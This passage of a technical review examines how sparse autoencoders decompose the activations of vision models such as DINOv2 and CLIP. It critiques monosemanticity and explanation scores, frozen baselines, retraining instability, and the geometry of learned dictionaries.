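Coverage needs a list of categories. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, avoided this by asking whether the images that activate an atom resemble each other. Their monosemanticity score uses a separate network, usually DINOv2, to compute the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ between every two images in a large collection. It then weights each pair by the atom's activations $\tilde a_n$ and $\tilde a_m$ on the two images, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

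$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n\, \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}.$$

The printed formula divides by the number of pairs, so an atom active on 1% of images could score at most about 0.0001. But the reported scores go up to 1.00. They were presumably computed with a version that divides by the total weight, as a weighted average should.

At five places in a CLIP model, the best original neuron scored 0.01, while the best SAE atom scored between 0.57 and 1.00. The best score among tens of thousands of atoms is a poor summary, though, because an atom that fires on just two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1. The comparison across all atoms is more convincing. Even when the SAE had only as many atoms as the layer had neurons, about 90% of its atoms scored higher than the neurons did. Sparser codes scored higher but fit less well, with $R^2$ falling from 0.75 with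 50 active atoms to 0.67 with 20 and 0.31 with one.

Pach and colleagues then compared the score with human judgments. Each question showed the 16 images that most activated each of two units, arranged in two grids, and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The study had 71 participants and 1,000 questions, and used the majority of three answers to each question. People agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56%, hardly better than guessing, when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 94% when they differed by 0.8 or more.

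The score reflects how similar an atom's top images look to people. But participants saw only those images, so the study could not have shown whether an atom whose strongest activations all come from images of koalas also responds weakly to many other things.

### Atoms shared across networks

If atoms reflect the structure of images and not the quirks of one network, different networks should have many of them in common. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a single SAE on the last layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a transformer trained on labelled images. Each network has its own encoder and its own dictionary, but all three share one code of 6,144 coefficients. At each training step they pick one network $i$ at random, encode its activations $A^{(i)}$ and use the code to reconstruct the activations of every network $j$ for the same images:

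$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} \big\lVert A^{(j)} - \Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\, D^{(j)} \big\rVert_F ,$$

where $\Psi^{(i)}$ is the encoder of network $i$ and $D^{(j)}$ the dictionary of network $j$. The code from one network predicted the activations of the others better than their means did, so the networks do share some structure.

To see which atoms are shared, Thasarathan and colleagues computed the entropy of each atom's firings across the three networks, scaled so that an atom firing equally often in all three gets 1. More than 1,000 atoms were at this maximum. A second group clustered around 0.6, which is about what an atom gets if it fires equally often in two networks and never in the third ($\log 2 / \log 3 \approx 0.63$). A few atoms fired almost only for DINOv2, responding to converging perspective lines, tilted scenes and the corners of boxes.

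An atom can fire equally often for each network but on different inputs. When an atom fired for DINOv2, it fired for both other networks on the same input only 27% of the time on average, and the figures for the other two were 34% and 33%. The atoms that contributed most to the reconstruction coincided 50% to 80% of the time. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that important atoms tend to be universal, citing a correlation of 0.63 between importance and the number of coincident firings. Some of that correlation is built in, because an atom that fires often will score higher on both measures.

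The training objective also rewards shared atoms, so they might not appear without it. To test this, Thasarathan and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on each network separately and counted how many universal atoms had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They found matches for 23% of the atoms in SigLIP, 26% in DINOv2 and 38% in the transformer trained on labels, and none for random vectors. It's hard to say how much of the mismatch comes from the universal training, because two ordinary SAEs trained on the same network may not match much better.

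### A test with known features

Nobody knows the true features of DINOv2, so no experiment on it can count how many an SAE has found. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore generated artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation a sum of about 20 of them, with coefficients around 1. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 atoms and a target of 20 active ones, to match the data. Besides TopK and BatchTopK, they tested JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each atom, and Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the activations from nested subsets of their atoms.

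When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three methods explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a dictionary atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

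Such a low recovery rate can go with a decent fit because common features account for most of the activity. The features' frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, so the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. Missing the rare features therefore worsens an SAE's fit only slightly, but a researcher may be looking for one of them.

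The artificial data is also harder than typical vision data because its features interfere more. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, interference gives an inactive feature an inner product of around $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$ with the activation, compared with about 1 for an active feature. Among 3,180 inactive features, around 40 will look at least as strong as a typical active one. With 30 active features in 768 dimensions, the interference is only about 0.2, and an inactive feature would almost never look that strong. But TopK worked despite the same interference when the features were equally common, so interference can't be the whole reason the other types failed. The result is a concern for vision because researchers used BatchTopK, one of the types that failed, for several of the DINOv2 and CLIP dictionaries.

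### Autoencoders with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which random values replace something the SAE would normally learn:

- In the frozen decoder, the atoms are random directions that never change. Only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each atom may move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.
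- In the frozen encoder, the encoder's directions are random, so what activates each atom is largely fixed in advance. The SAE learns only the thresholds and the atoms.

All the scores come from language models. In sparse probing, a classifier has to recognize a concept, such as a person's profession, from the single most relevant atom, and guessing gives 0.5. Causal editing swaps coefficients between two inputs and checks whether one fact changes while others stay the same, for example whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active atoms in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

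| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe what activates each atom and then predict from the description which texts would activate it. The predictions were about as accurate for the soft-frozen decoder (0.88) as for the fully trained SAE (0.90). They conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current metrics aren't enough to confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

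The claim that the baselines match trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is too strong. The main comparison uses whichever baseline did best on each metric, and no single baseline did well on all of them. Across 30 comparisons covering different layers and models, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on editing, though each version had only three training runs.

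The soft-frozen decoder's atoms can also move far from their random starting directions. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction $r$ can be written as $0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$, where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$. Since a random $r$ is almost perpendicular to any given feature, training can give the atom a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the atoms have practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature, but atoms can still learn a lot about a feature at a cosine of 0.6.

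The other two baselines, a frozen decoder and a frozen encoder, are easier to interpret with the right metric. Probing and automatic descriptions depend only on when an atom is active, which the encoder determines. A frozen decoder leaves the encoder free to learn, so a good probing score there is little evidence of whether the encoder's detectors are meaningful. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of atoms had descriptions that scored above 0.7, but the probing score was still more than 60% of the way from chance to the trained SAE's score. With tens of thousands of random detectors to choose from, one will usually correlate with the concept.

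The evidence for vision is much weaker. In an appendix, Korznikov and colleagues compared existing SAEs for layers 3, 5, 7 and 9 of CLIP ViT-B/32 with SAEs of the same shape that had random, untrained weights. They selected rarely active atoms and displayed ImageNet images that activated them at different strengths. Some trained atoms in layers 3 and 9 looked clearer than the random ones, while many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They used no scores, raters or frozen baselines, so the comparison shows only that the difference isn't always obvious to the eye.

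### Why retraining gives different atoms

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 atoms trained on the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their atoms between runs. Paulo and Belrose found the same problem in three language models and with several types of SAE. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for DINOv2 were no more consistent with one another.

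One cause is that many different dictionaries fit about equally well. Finding the best one is computationally intractable in general, and without strong assumptions about the data there may not be a unique best one. The result therefore depends heavily on the random initialization. Korznikov and colleagues tracked one SAE through training and found that after 5% of the steps its explained variance had reached 0.80, close to its final 0.86, while most atoms had barely turned from their initial directions. Two such runs would start with different random atoms and probably wouldn't end up with the same ones. Curved structure in the activations could make this worse, since different sets of atoms can cover the same curve.

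TopK SAEs depended more on the random initialization than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty did, even at the same sparsity. This is hard to reconcile with the synthetic test, in which TopK recovered the most features. It suggests that real activations differ in important ways from sums of independent random directions. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's atoms as a useful way to decompose activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

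*Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposes a remedy for vision models. An ordinary SAE can place its atoms anywhere in the space. An archetypal SAE builds each atom as a weighted average of real activations $a_j$:

$$D_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, a_j, \qquad w_{ij} \geq 0, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1.$$

The archetypal constraint keeps every dictionary atom inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains all the activations. It applies only to the dictionary, so it works with TopK and other encoders. In a comparison of five dictionary-learning methods on four models, small changes to the training data could change an ordinary SAE's dictionary considerably. Older methods were more stable but reconstructed the activations less well. The archetypal constraint made SAEs more stable.

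Stability is useful, but it doesn't make the atoms correct. Principal components analysis also gives the same directions every time, which doesn't prove that a network uses them. The constraint may also exclude true features. If an activation is an equal mixture of 30 nearly perpendicular features, its cosine with each of them is only $1/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.18$. A feature that never occurs alone may therefore point well away from every activation and lie outside the hull. Chiaburu and colleagues found that the average cosine between an atom of an ordinary vision SAE and its closest patch activation was only 0.13 to 0.41. They count this against the atoms, but sparse coding would lead us to expect similarly low values.

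### Automatic explanations of image patches

Showing people thousands of atoms is slow, so researchers who study language models often have another language model do the explaining. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted this method to images in September 2026. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train an SAE on patch activations.
2. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have the vision-language model LLaVA write a caption for each square.
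3. For a given atom, show a language model the captions from five strongly activating images, with the atom's activation on each square, and ask what the squares that activate it have in common.
4. Give a language model that explanation and the captions from ten new images, five that activate the atom strongly and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation on each square.
5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations, which is the atom's score.

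They applied this to DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer, with images from a bird dataset, 100 ImageNet classes and Caltech 101, a set of object photographs. For each of the nine combinations of model and dataset, they trained a ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE and a matching-pursuit SAE, which repeatedly picks the atom that best fits what is left of the activation. Each SAE had 12,288 atoms. Mean scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.35 for ReLU, 0.02 to 0.16 for TopK and 0.28 to 0.43 for matching pursuit. When they shuffled the captions in one configuration, the score dropped from 0.35 to about zero, so the explanations carry information. In the last layer of DINOv2, on the bird images, atoms scored 0.35 and the original units 0.28, a much smaller advantage than Pach and colleagues found with their measure.

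In the user study, 16 participants with usable answers explained two atoms and predicted their activations themselves. Most recognized that one atom responded to branches and the other to water. The language model predicted the activations better, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.88 against participants' averages of 0.51 and 0.63. Across 14 images, the model's and participants' scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), so both tended to do worse on the same images. But the study included only two atoms, both easy to name, so it can't show that the score ranks atoms the way people would.

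Chiaburu and colleagues then compared seven measures across all 27 SAEs: the share of active atoms, $R^2$, the distance of atoms from the data, coherence, how many pairs of atoms are ever active together, the monosemanticity score and the new explanation score. Only three of the 21 pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations were in the opposite direction from what they expected. For instance, sparser codes went with higher coherence, although the linear representation hypothesis requires sparse codes and low coherence together. The monosemanticity and explanation scores did not correlate strongly with each other or with any other measure.

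This may not hold for better SAEs. About half of all atoms (roughly 6,000) were active at once in the ReLU SAEs, and a fifth (roughly 2,500) in the TopK SAEs. The activations have at most 768 dimensions, so this is not sparse coding in any useful sense. The monosemanticity scores were also tiny, between 0.0004 and 0.106, probably because Chiaburu and colleagues used the formula as printed, which mostly measures how often an atom fires. In all nine combinations of encoder and dataset, the SAE with more active atoms had the higher score.

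The ReLU SAEs may still be informative. On all three datasets, their coherence was 0.3146 for DINOv2 and 0.2111 for both of the other encoders. Training on different data should not produce identical values. The values are also close to what 12,288 random directions would give in 384 and 768 dimensions, so the atoms probably stayed near their random initial directions. If so, these SAEs are in effect an unplanned frozen-decoder baseline for vision, with an $R^2$ between 0.93 and 0.99 and explanation scores as high as 0.35.

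### What a good score can certify

A high monosemanticity or explanation score is good evidence that an atom is *active* on a recognizable kind of image. Random detectors rarely score as high, and people broadly agree with the scores when the differences are large. This evidence may be enough for finding or sorting images.

Neither score uses the decoder, so neither is evidence about the atom's direction. Steering does use the decoder. Pach and colleagues fixed the coefficient of a single CLIP atom at a high value and passed the decoded result to LLaVA along with a white image. The prompt asked for a love poem, but as they raised the coefficient of an atom for pencils, LLaVA's response changed into a text about pencils. This shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the network normally relies on it.

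Scores for single atoms also don't show that a whole code describes an image well. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this in language models by comparing words by how many active atoms they share. This overlap recovered human categories such as *bird* no better than the original activations did, and it was essentially unrelated to how typical a bird people consider a robin or a penguin to be. There is no equivalent result for vision.

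Claims that an SAE has found the network's own features need stronger support. The atoms should reappear after retraining, and the SAE should clearly beat all three frozen baselines on the metric used to support the claim. Korznikov and colleagues recommend running those baselines alongside every new type of SAE. For DINOv2 and CLIP, researchers could train the baselines at the same sparsity and repeat Pach and colleagues' user study on the baselines' atoms. If people found the top images for the frozen encoder's atoms just as coherent, the similarity of an atom's top images would no longer be evidence that the SAE had learned anything.

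## The geometry of a dictionary learned from DINOv2

If sparse coding describes DINOv2 well, a dictionary learned from its activations should have nearly perpendicular atoms that each fire rarely. Fel and colleagues found that most of a 32,000-atom dictionary fits this description, but that it also contains tight clusters of similar atoms, pairs that point in almost opposite directions, and three atoms that fire throughout the dataset. They take these departures as a reason to look for a different model. However, this kind of SAE would probably produce several of them even if the network stored its features as sparse coding describes, so they are weaker evidence against sparse coding than they seem.

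### Training the dictionary

The network is the base-size DINOv2 with four registers, which represents each image as 261 tokens of 768 dimensions. Fel and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on its activations for 1.4 million ImageNet images, or about 365 million tokens. Each token has an average of eight active atoms, and the average atom is active on one token in 4,000. The reconstruction has an $R^2$ above 0.88, which is an FVU below 0.12.

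Fel and colleagues used an archetypal SAE, which builds its atoms from averages of real activations, because ordinary SAEs are unstable. In *Archetypal SAE*, TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 from different random starting points had atoms with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5, even under the best possible matching. Averaging over hundreds of millions of tokens would take too much computation, so they first grouped the tokens into 128,000 clusters and built the atoms from the cluster centres. The conference version of the study specifies a relaxed form of the method, which lets atoms move slightly outside the convex hull of the centres.

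### What each task draws on

To find out which atoms matter for a task, Fel and colleagues start from a linear readout, which multiplies the activations $A$ by a weight matrix $W$ with one row per output. Replacing $A$ with its sparse code gives

$$Y = AW^{\top} \approx Z\,(DW^{\top}).$$

The entry of $DW^{\top}$ for atom $i$ and output $j$ is the amount by which one unit of the atom changes that output. Multiplying it by the atom's average coefficient gives the atom's score,

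$$\text{score}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}(z_i)\, D_i W_j^{\top}.$$

For a given output, the scores of all the atoms add up to its average value on the reconstructed activations. Fel and colleagues cite a proof that for linear readouts this score is the best measure of importance, judged by how much the output changes when atoms are removed. However, an atom with the same coefficient on every token can score highly even though it shifts the output equally for every image and doesn't help tell images apart. The score also leaves out anything the readout uses from the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. That could matter for depth, which needed an $R^2$ of about 0.9 in the quantization test on DINOv3.

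They scored the atoms for three tasks. The table's last column describes the 500 highest-scoring atoms after projecting them onto their two directions of greatest variance.

| Task | Readout | What the top atoms respond to | Top 500 atoms in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | ImageNet classes | Objects, their parts, and "Elsewhere" | Widely scattered |
| Segmentation | ADE20K scenes | Borders of objects | An arc |
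| Depth estimation | NYU Depth, 256 depth bins | Perspective, shadows, changes in texture | Two groups |

Classification uses more of the dictionary than the other tasks do. Fel and colleagues attribute this to the higher rank of the classification readout, so the difference may reflect the number of classes more than any property of DINOv2.

For many ImageNet classes, one of the most important atoms is an "Elsewhere" atom, which fires on most of the image except the object. In a photograph of a rabbit, it fires on the grass and the sky but not on the rabbit. When the rabbit is removed, the atom stops firing everywhere, so it isn't a background detector. Fel and colleagues confirmed this by hiding random parts of an image, using 8,000 runs of the network per explanation, and found that the atom depended most on the animal. A heatmap of where an atom fires can therefore be a poor guide to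 what it responds to.

They first interpreted these atoms as learned negation, meaning that the object exists but this token is not part of it. The conference version adds the possibility that DINOv2 spreads evidence about the object over the rest of the image. This would be useful because the classifier averages all the patch tokens and could still recognize a partly hidden object.

The SAE could also create the "except on the object" pattern itself. Suppose every token carries the feature "this image contains a rabbit", and tokens on the rabbit also carry "this patch shows a rabbit". The second feature occurs only where the first one does. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved that the best dictionary under an L1 penalty cannot keep such a pair as two separate atoms. One solution is to combine both features in a single atom for tokens on the rabbit.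 The broad atom is then active everywhere except on the rabbit, like an "Elsewhere" atom, without any negation in the network.

This explanation is an inference, because Dorrell tested the theory on a language model and the DINOv2 dictionary came from a BatchTopK SAE with no L1 penalty, although a limit of eight atoms also favors using one atom instead of two. A linear probe could test the explanation if it were trained on background patches to detect whether an image contains a rabbit, then applied to patches on the rabbit. If the probe still detects the rabbit there, the feature is present but missing from the SAE's output. If the network computes a negation, the probe should fail on those patches.

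**Border atoms.** The top 50 atoms for segmentation all fire along outlines, such as the edges of animals' ears, towers or the spines of sea urchins. This is a little surprising, since a segmentation readout also has to label the insides of objects. Border atoms may rank highly because each is useful for many classes, whereas an atom for grass is useful for only one or two. The ranking may therefore reflect the scoring as much as what segmentation needs.

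**Depth atoms.** DINOv2 learned from flat images without any depth measurements, yet a linear readout can estimate depth from its activations. Fel and colleagues altered images in five ways and recorded how the 100 atoms most important for depth responded. The atoms fell into three groups:

- Atoms for perspective, such as converging lines, were sensitive to warping the image and to a filter that keeps only fine detail.
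- Atoms for shadows and soft changes in lighting were sensitive mainly to a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.
- Atoms for abrupt changes in texture or sharpness were sensitive to both the median filter and ordinary blurring.

Human vision uses the same three kinds of cue. However, many atoms responded to a mixture of alterations, and the label "shadow" depends largely on a median filter that also removes fine texture. The grouping is plausible, but it would be more convincing if the experiment had changed only the shadows in a scene.

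### Atoms for particular tokens

Fel and colleagues also averaged each atom's activation at each of the 261 token positions and computed the entropy of these averages, which is low for atoms that fire at only a few positions. Most atoms fire all over the image. One fires in every image, but only on the class token, and seems to do little more than identify that token. Hundreds fire only on the registers.

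The register-only atoms respond to properties of the whole image, such as lighting, motion blur, artistic style, water reflections or wide-angle lens distortion. Darcet and colleagues found that networks without registers repurpose background patches for internal computation, and these atoms give some idea of what the registers hold.

The class token is also meant to summarize the image, but only one atom fires only on the class token. The rest of its content must use atoms that also fire on other tokens. This would make sense if the class token mostly records which objects are present, since patches on those objects carry the same information.

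### How far the atoms are from perpendicular

Fel and colleagues use a Grassmannian frame as the standard for a well-spread dictionary. This is a set of directions in which the largest absolute cosine between any two is as small as possible. No formula gives the best frame for 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions, so they approximated it with an algorithm that ran for six hours on a GPU.

| 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions | Largest absolute cosine |
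|---|---|
| Welch–Rankin lower bound | 0.036 |
| Approximate Grassmannian frame | 0.066 |
| Random directions (expected value) | about 0.21 |
| Dictionary learned from DINOv2 | close to 1 |

The dictionary clearly fails the quasi-orthogonality condition of the linear representation hypothesis by this measure. But a single pair of atoms can bring the largest cosine close to 1, so the whole distribution is more informative. Most pairs are nearly perpendicular, but fewer cosines are very close to zero than for random directions, and many more are large. The singular values of the dictionary, which measure how much of the atoms' length lies along each of 768 perpendicular directions, also fall off quickly, so the atoms are concentrated in some parts of the space and leave others almost empty.

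A Grassmannian frame is a stricter standard than sparse coding needs. The hypothesis requires only that cosines be below some small $\varepsilon$, and random directions would usually satisfy that despite being far from a Grassmannian frame. An even spread is also best only if all features are about equally important and occur independently, which is unlikely in photographs.

Two other findings fit sparse coding, though neither is strong evidence for it. First, the atoms don't line up with individual units of the network. On the Hoyer score, which is 1 for an atom that uses a single unit, random directions score about 0.2 and the learned atoms only slightly higher. But the axes of a transformer's token space have no special status, so almost any method would find directions like these. Second, most atoms fire selectively, and those that fire rarely tend to fire more strongly. However, the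 average firing rate follows from the choice of eight active atoms out of 32,000.

### Which overlaps cause trouble

Large cosines matter in sparse coding because they can cause interference. Whether they do depends on how the atoms are used. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference between two atoms as

$$I_{ij} = (D_i D_j^{\top})\; \mathbb{E}(z_i z_j).$$

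The second factor is how often the two atoms are active together, multiplied by how large their coefficients are when that happens. If two atoms are never active together, they have no effective interference, however similar their directions are. Costa and Tolooshams tested the measure on SAEs for a small language model and for images of handwritten digits. Fel and colleagues computed both factors for DINOv2 but did not combine them this way.

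The tight clusters in the DINOv2 dictionary are a more serious problem for sparse coding than the opposite pairs, although both count equally towards coherence, which ignores the sign of the cosine. Suppose that a readout takes inner products with the atoms and sets negative results to zero. If two atoms have a cosine of 0.9, activating one gives the other a large positive inner product, so both may register as active. If the cosine is $-0.9$, the inner product is negative and is set to zero, which is correct because the second atom is off.

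### Opposite atoms

The pairs of nearly opposite atoms in the DINOv2 dictionary often have opposite meanings. Fel and colleagues show pairs for a white shirt and a black shirt, a person on the left and a person on the right, and vertical and horizontal lines. They describe these pairs as compatible with sparse coding in one place and as a departure from a Grassmannian dictionary in another. Both descriptions are fair, because the pairs violate the formal condition on cosines but are still sparse, linear features.

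The non-negative code is a likely cause. Suppose that the network stores shirt colour as a single number $s$ along a direction $h$, positive for white and negative for black. An SAE that allowed negative coefficients could represent this with one atom. An SAE with non-negative coefficients needs two:

$$s\,h = \max(s, 0)\,h + \max(-s, 0)\,(-h).$$

The atoms $h$ and $-h$ have a cosine of $-1$ and are never active together. One ordinary linear feature is therefore enough to raise the dictionary's coherence to its maximum.

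*AbsTopK (2025)* makes the same argument about axes such as male–female or positive–negative sentiment, and proposes keeping the $k$ coefficients with the largest absolute values, whatever their sign. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders (2026)* also keeps coefficients of either sign, but selects them with learned thresholds. It notes that splitting a two-way axis doubles the number of atoms needed to represent it. Dorrell cites an experiment by Sun and colleagues on the language model Gemma 2, in which opposite pairs appeared with non-negative codes and disappeared with AbsTopK. Fel and colleagues used only non-negative codes, so training an SAE with signed codes on the same DINOv2 activations would show how many of their pairs also disappear.

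Some pairs might survive. In Elhage and colleagues' small network, separate features also ended up in opposite directions, because features that rarely occur together can share an axis with little interference. The pair for vertical and horizontal lines may instead arise because orientation is circular. A line rotated by 180 degrees looks the same, so vertical and horizontal lie opposite each other on a circle that represents orientation. If DINOv2 uses such a circle, the dictionary should also have atoms for the two diagonals, opposite each other and perpendicular to the first pair. The feature would then have two dimensions, so neither form of the code would describe it completely.

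### Atoms that are always in use

Three atoms activate weakly across the entire dataset. They encode whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. Fel and colleagues conclude that the representation is partly dense, with a few constantly active position features alongside thousands of selective ones.

The non-negative code may again explain why there are three of them. Dorrell studied an SAE that encodes a single number and proved that the best solution never needs more than two atoms. When the L1 penalty is small, it needs one atom if the number is at its minimum more than half the time, and otherwise two atoms pointing in opposite directions. Horizontal position varies across the whole image, so it should need two atoms, which matches "left" and "right". Vertical position would need only one if DINOv2 encoded how close a patch is to the bottom but did not distinguish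 heights in the upper part of the image. The three atoms would then come from two signed coordinates. This agrees with a separate measurement by Fel and colleagues, in which position takes up about two dimensions in the last layers.

The density is almost certainly real, because every patch has a position. It is consistent with the formal hypothesis, which limits how many atoms are active for one token but not how often each atom may be used. But it conflicts with the usual explanation of superposition, which relies on features being absent most of the time. Only three of the 32,000 atoms are dense in this way, so a sparse code plus a small dense part would describe the data well.

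### Unequal variance and shared components

Fel and colleagues suggest that the method may cause atoms to crowd in some directions. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and an SAE that minimizes squared error will place more atoms where there is more variance to explain. They also speculate that the network's last normalization layer stretches the space in some directions, so covering those regions takes more atoms.

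The crowding and much of the higher coherence are in fact a single finding. If $p_l$ is the share of the atoms' total squared length that lies along the $l$-th singular direction, the average squared cosine over all pairs of atoms is

$$\frac{1}{c^2}\sum_{i,j} (D_i D_j^{\top})^2 = \sum_{l} p_l^2 .$$

When the atoms are spread evenly over 768 dimensions, the right-hand side is $1/768$ and a typical cosine is 0.036. If half of the squared length were spread evenly over 50 dimensions and the other half evenly over the remaining 718, a typical cosine would be 0.073, about twice as large. A dictionary whose singular values fall quickly must therefore have larger cosines on average, even without clusters.

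The convex hull constraint can also raise the cosines between atoms, because atoms that are averages of activations can all share whatever the activations have in common. If 10% of each atom's squared length lay along the mean activation and the rest pointed in unrelated directions, any two atoms would have a cosine of about 0.1, which is more than the largest in the Grassmannian frame. Averaging increases the shared fraction because it cancels the parts in which activations differ and keeps the part they have in common.

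The opposite pairs show that this effect has limits. If two atoms each have a share $s$ of their squared length along the same side of a common direction, their cosine is at least $2s - 1$. For a pair with a cosine of $-0.9$, $s$ is therefore at most 5%, so at least some atoms have almost no common component. Since most pairs of atoms are nearly perpendicular, a large common component is unlikely to be widespread.

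The hull constraint also makes the random baseline less suitable. Fel and colleagues say the dictionary starts from random directions and becomes more coherent during training. But an archetypal SAE would normally start with random averages of cluster centres, which already favour the directions in which the activations vary most. Better baselines would be a dictionary of such random averages, or random directions with the same covariance as the activations. If the learned dictionary had the same singular values as these baselines, its crowding would reflect the spread of the activations and would be little evidence of how the network arranges its features.

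Neither effect easily explains the tight clusters. Unequal variance makes cosines larger overall, and a small common component adds a little to all of them, but neither gives a few groups of atoms cosines far above the rest. So the clusters are harder to dismiss as a product of the method than the falling singular values are. They might be groups of related features, or many atoms covering one continuous feature.

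### Why atoms for the same task are similar

The 100 highest-scoring atoms for each task are more similar to one another than randomly chosen atoms are. Their singular values also fall off faster, especially for segmentation and depth, so each group lies mostly in a low-dimensional subspace. Fel and colleagues conclude that each task uses its own small, specialized part of the space. Sparse coding doesn't predict that atoms would be organized into task-aligned subspaces.

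Selection could produce some of this similarity. An atom scores highly partly because it points in the same direction as the readout's weights, so high-scoring atoms also tend to point in similar directions to each other. The size of this effect depends on the dictionary. Among 32,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the 100 that best match a given readout direction have an average cosine with it of about 0.11. The average cosine between two of these directions is then about $0.11^2 \approx 0.012$, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.036 for random pairs. If the atoms were spread over only 100 dimensions, the same selection would give an average cosine of about 0.30 with the readout and 0.09 between atoms. The DINOv2 dictionary is unevenly spread, so selection probably matters more than it would among random directions.

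The readouts may also have few dimensions. The depth readout has 256 outputs, but depth is a single quantity, so neighbouring depth bins probably have similar weights. High-scoring atoms would then have to match a few directions. Classification has many distinct outputs, which may be why its atoms are the most scattered.

Random subsets of atoms are therefore a weak comparison, because they weren't selected to match anything. A stronger one would draw random readout directions with the same covariance as the activations, find the top 100 atoms for each and measure how similar those atoms are. The random readouts could also have the same number of dimensions as the real ones. If the atoms for segmentation and depth were still more alike than those for the random readouts, the subspaces would be a property of DINOv2. The border atoms are the best candidates, since they also share an obvious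 visual property.

### Atoms that fire together

Fel and colleagues also asked whether atoms that often fire together point in similar directions. They compared the co-activation matrix $Z^{\top}Z$ with the matrix of cosines $DD^{\top}$ and found a correlation of 0.28, which accounts for 8% of the variance. They conclude that co-activation influences the geometry of the dictionary only weakly.

In a footnote, they add that even this weak correlation may be built in. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding everything up gives

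$$\operatorname{tr}(Z^{\top}Z\,DD^{\top}) = \operatorname{tr}(D^{\top}Z^{\top}Z\,D) \approx \operatorname{tr}(A^{\top}A),$$

which is always positive. The sum, however, includes each atom paired with itself, and those terms are positive in any dictionary. The terms for pairs of different atoms could add up to a negative number without making the total negative. The algebra therefore doesn't guarantee a positive correlation between different atoms. If the reported figure includes the self-pairs, they probably account for part of the 0.28.

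The design of the SAE also affects the correlation. With only eight active atoms per token, a second, nearly identical atom adds little, so similar atoms tend to replace each other instead of firing together. Costa and Tolooshams showed that an SAE is pushed to make co-active atoms perpendicular if its encoder and decoder share the same unit-length weights and it has no bias. A separate encoder, such as the one Fel and colleagues trained, can leave more overlap. The same network could therefore give different correlations with different SAEs, so a value of 0.28 is weak evidence of how DINOv2 itself relates features that occur together.

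The co-activation matrix also shows no clear division into groups. Its eigenvalues fall smoothly, without the gaps that a few separate groups of atoms would produce. The eigenvalues lie between those of a random matrix with the same sparsity and those of a shuffled copy of the matrix, so co-activation isn't random either. Many small or overlapping groups could also produce a smooth curve.

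## The shape of activations measured without a dictionary

Some oddities of the DINOv2 dictionary may come from the SAE rather than the network. Measuring the activations directly avoids this problem because it doesn't assume that they are sums of atoms. Researchers did this first with image classifiers and later with vision transformers, and generally found that activations occupy far fewer dimensions than the layer has. Several concluded that activations lie on smooth or curved surfaces, but a sparse code would produce most of the same measurements, so the evidence for curvature is weaker than it looks.

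### Object manifolds

A network's activations for many photographs of dogs form a cloud of points. Researchers call this cloud an object manifold, although it need not be smooth. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2018) explains how the shape of these clouds limits a linear classifier's ability to separate them. *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) extends the theory to clouds with correlated positions and applies it to trained networks.

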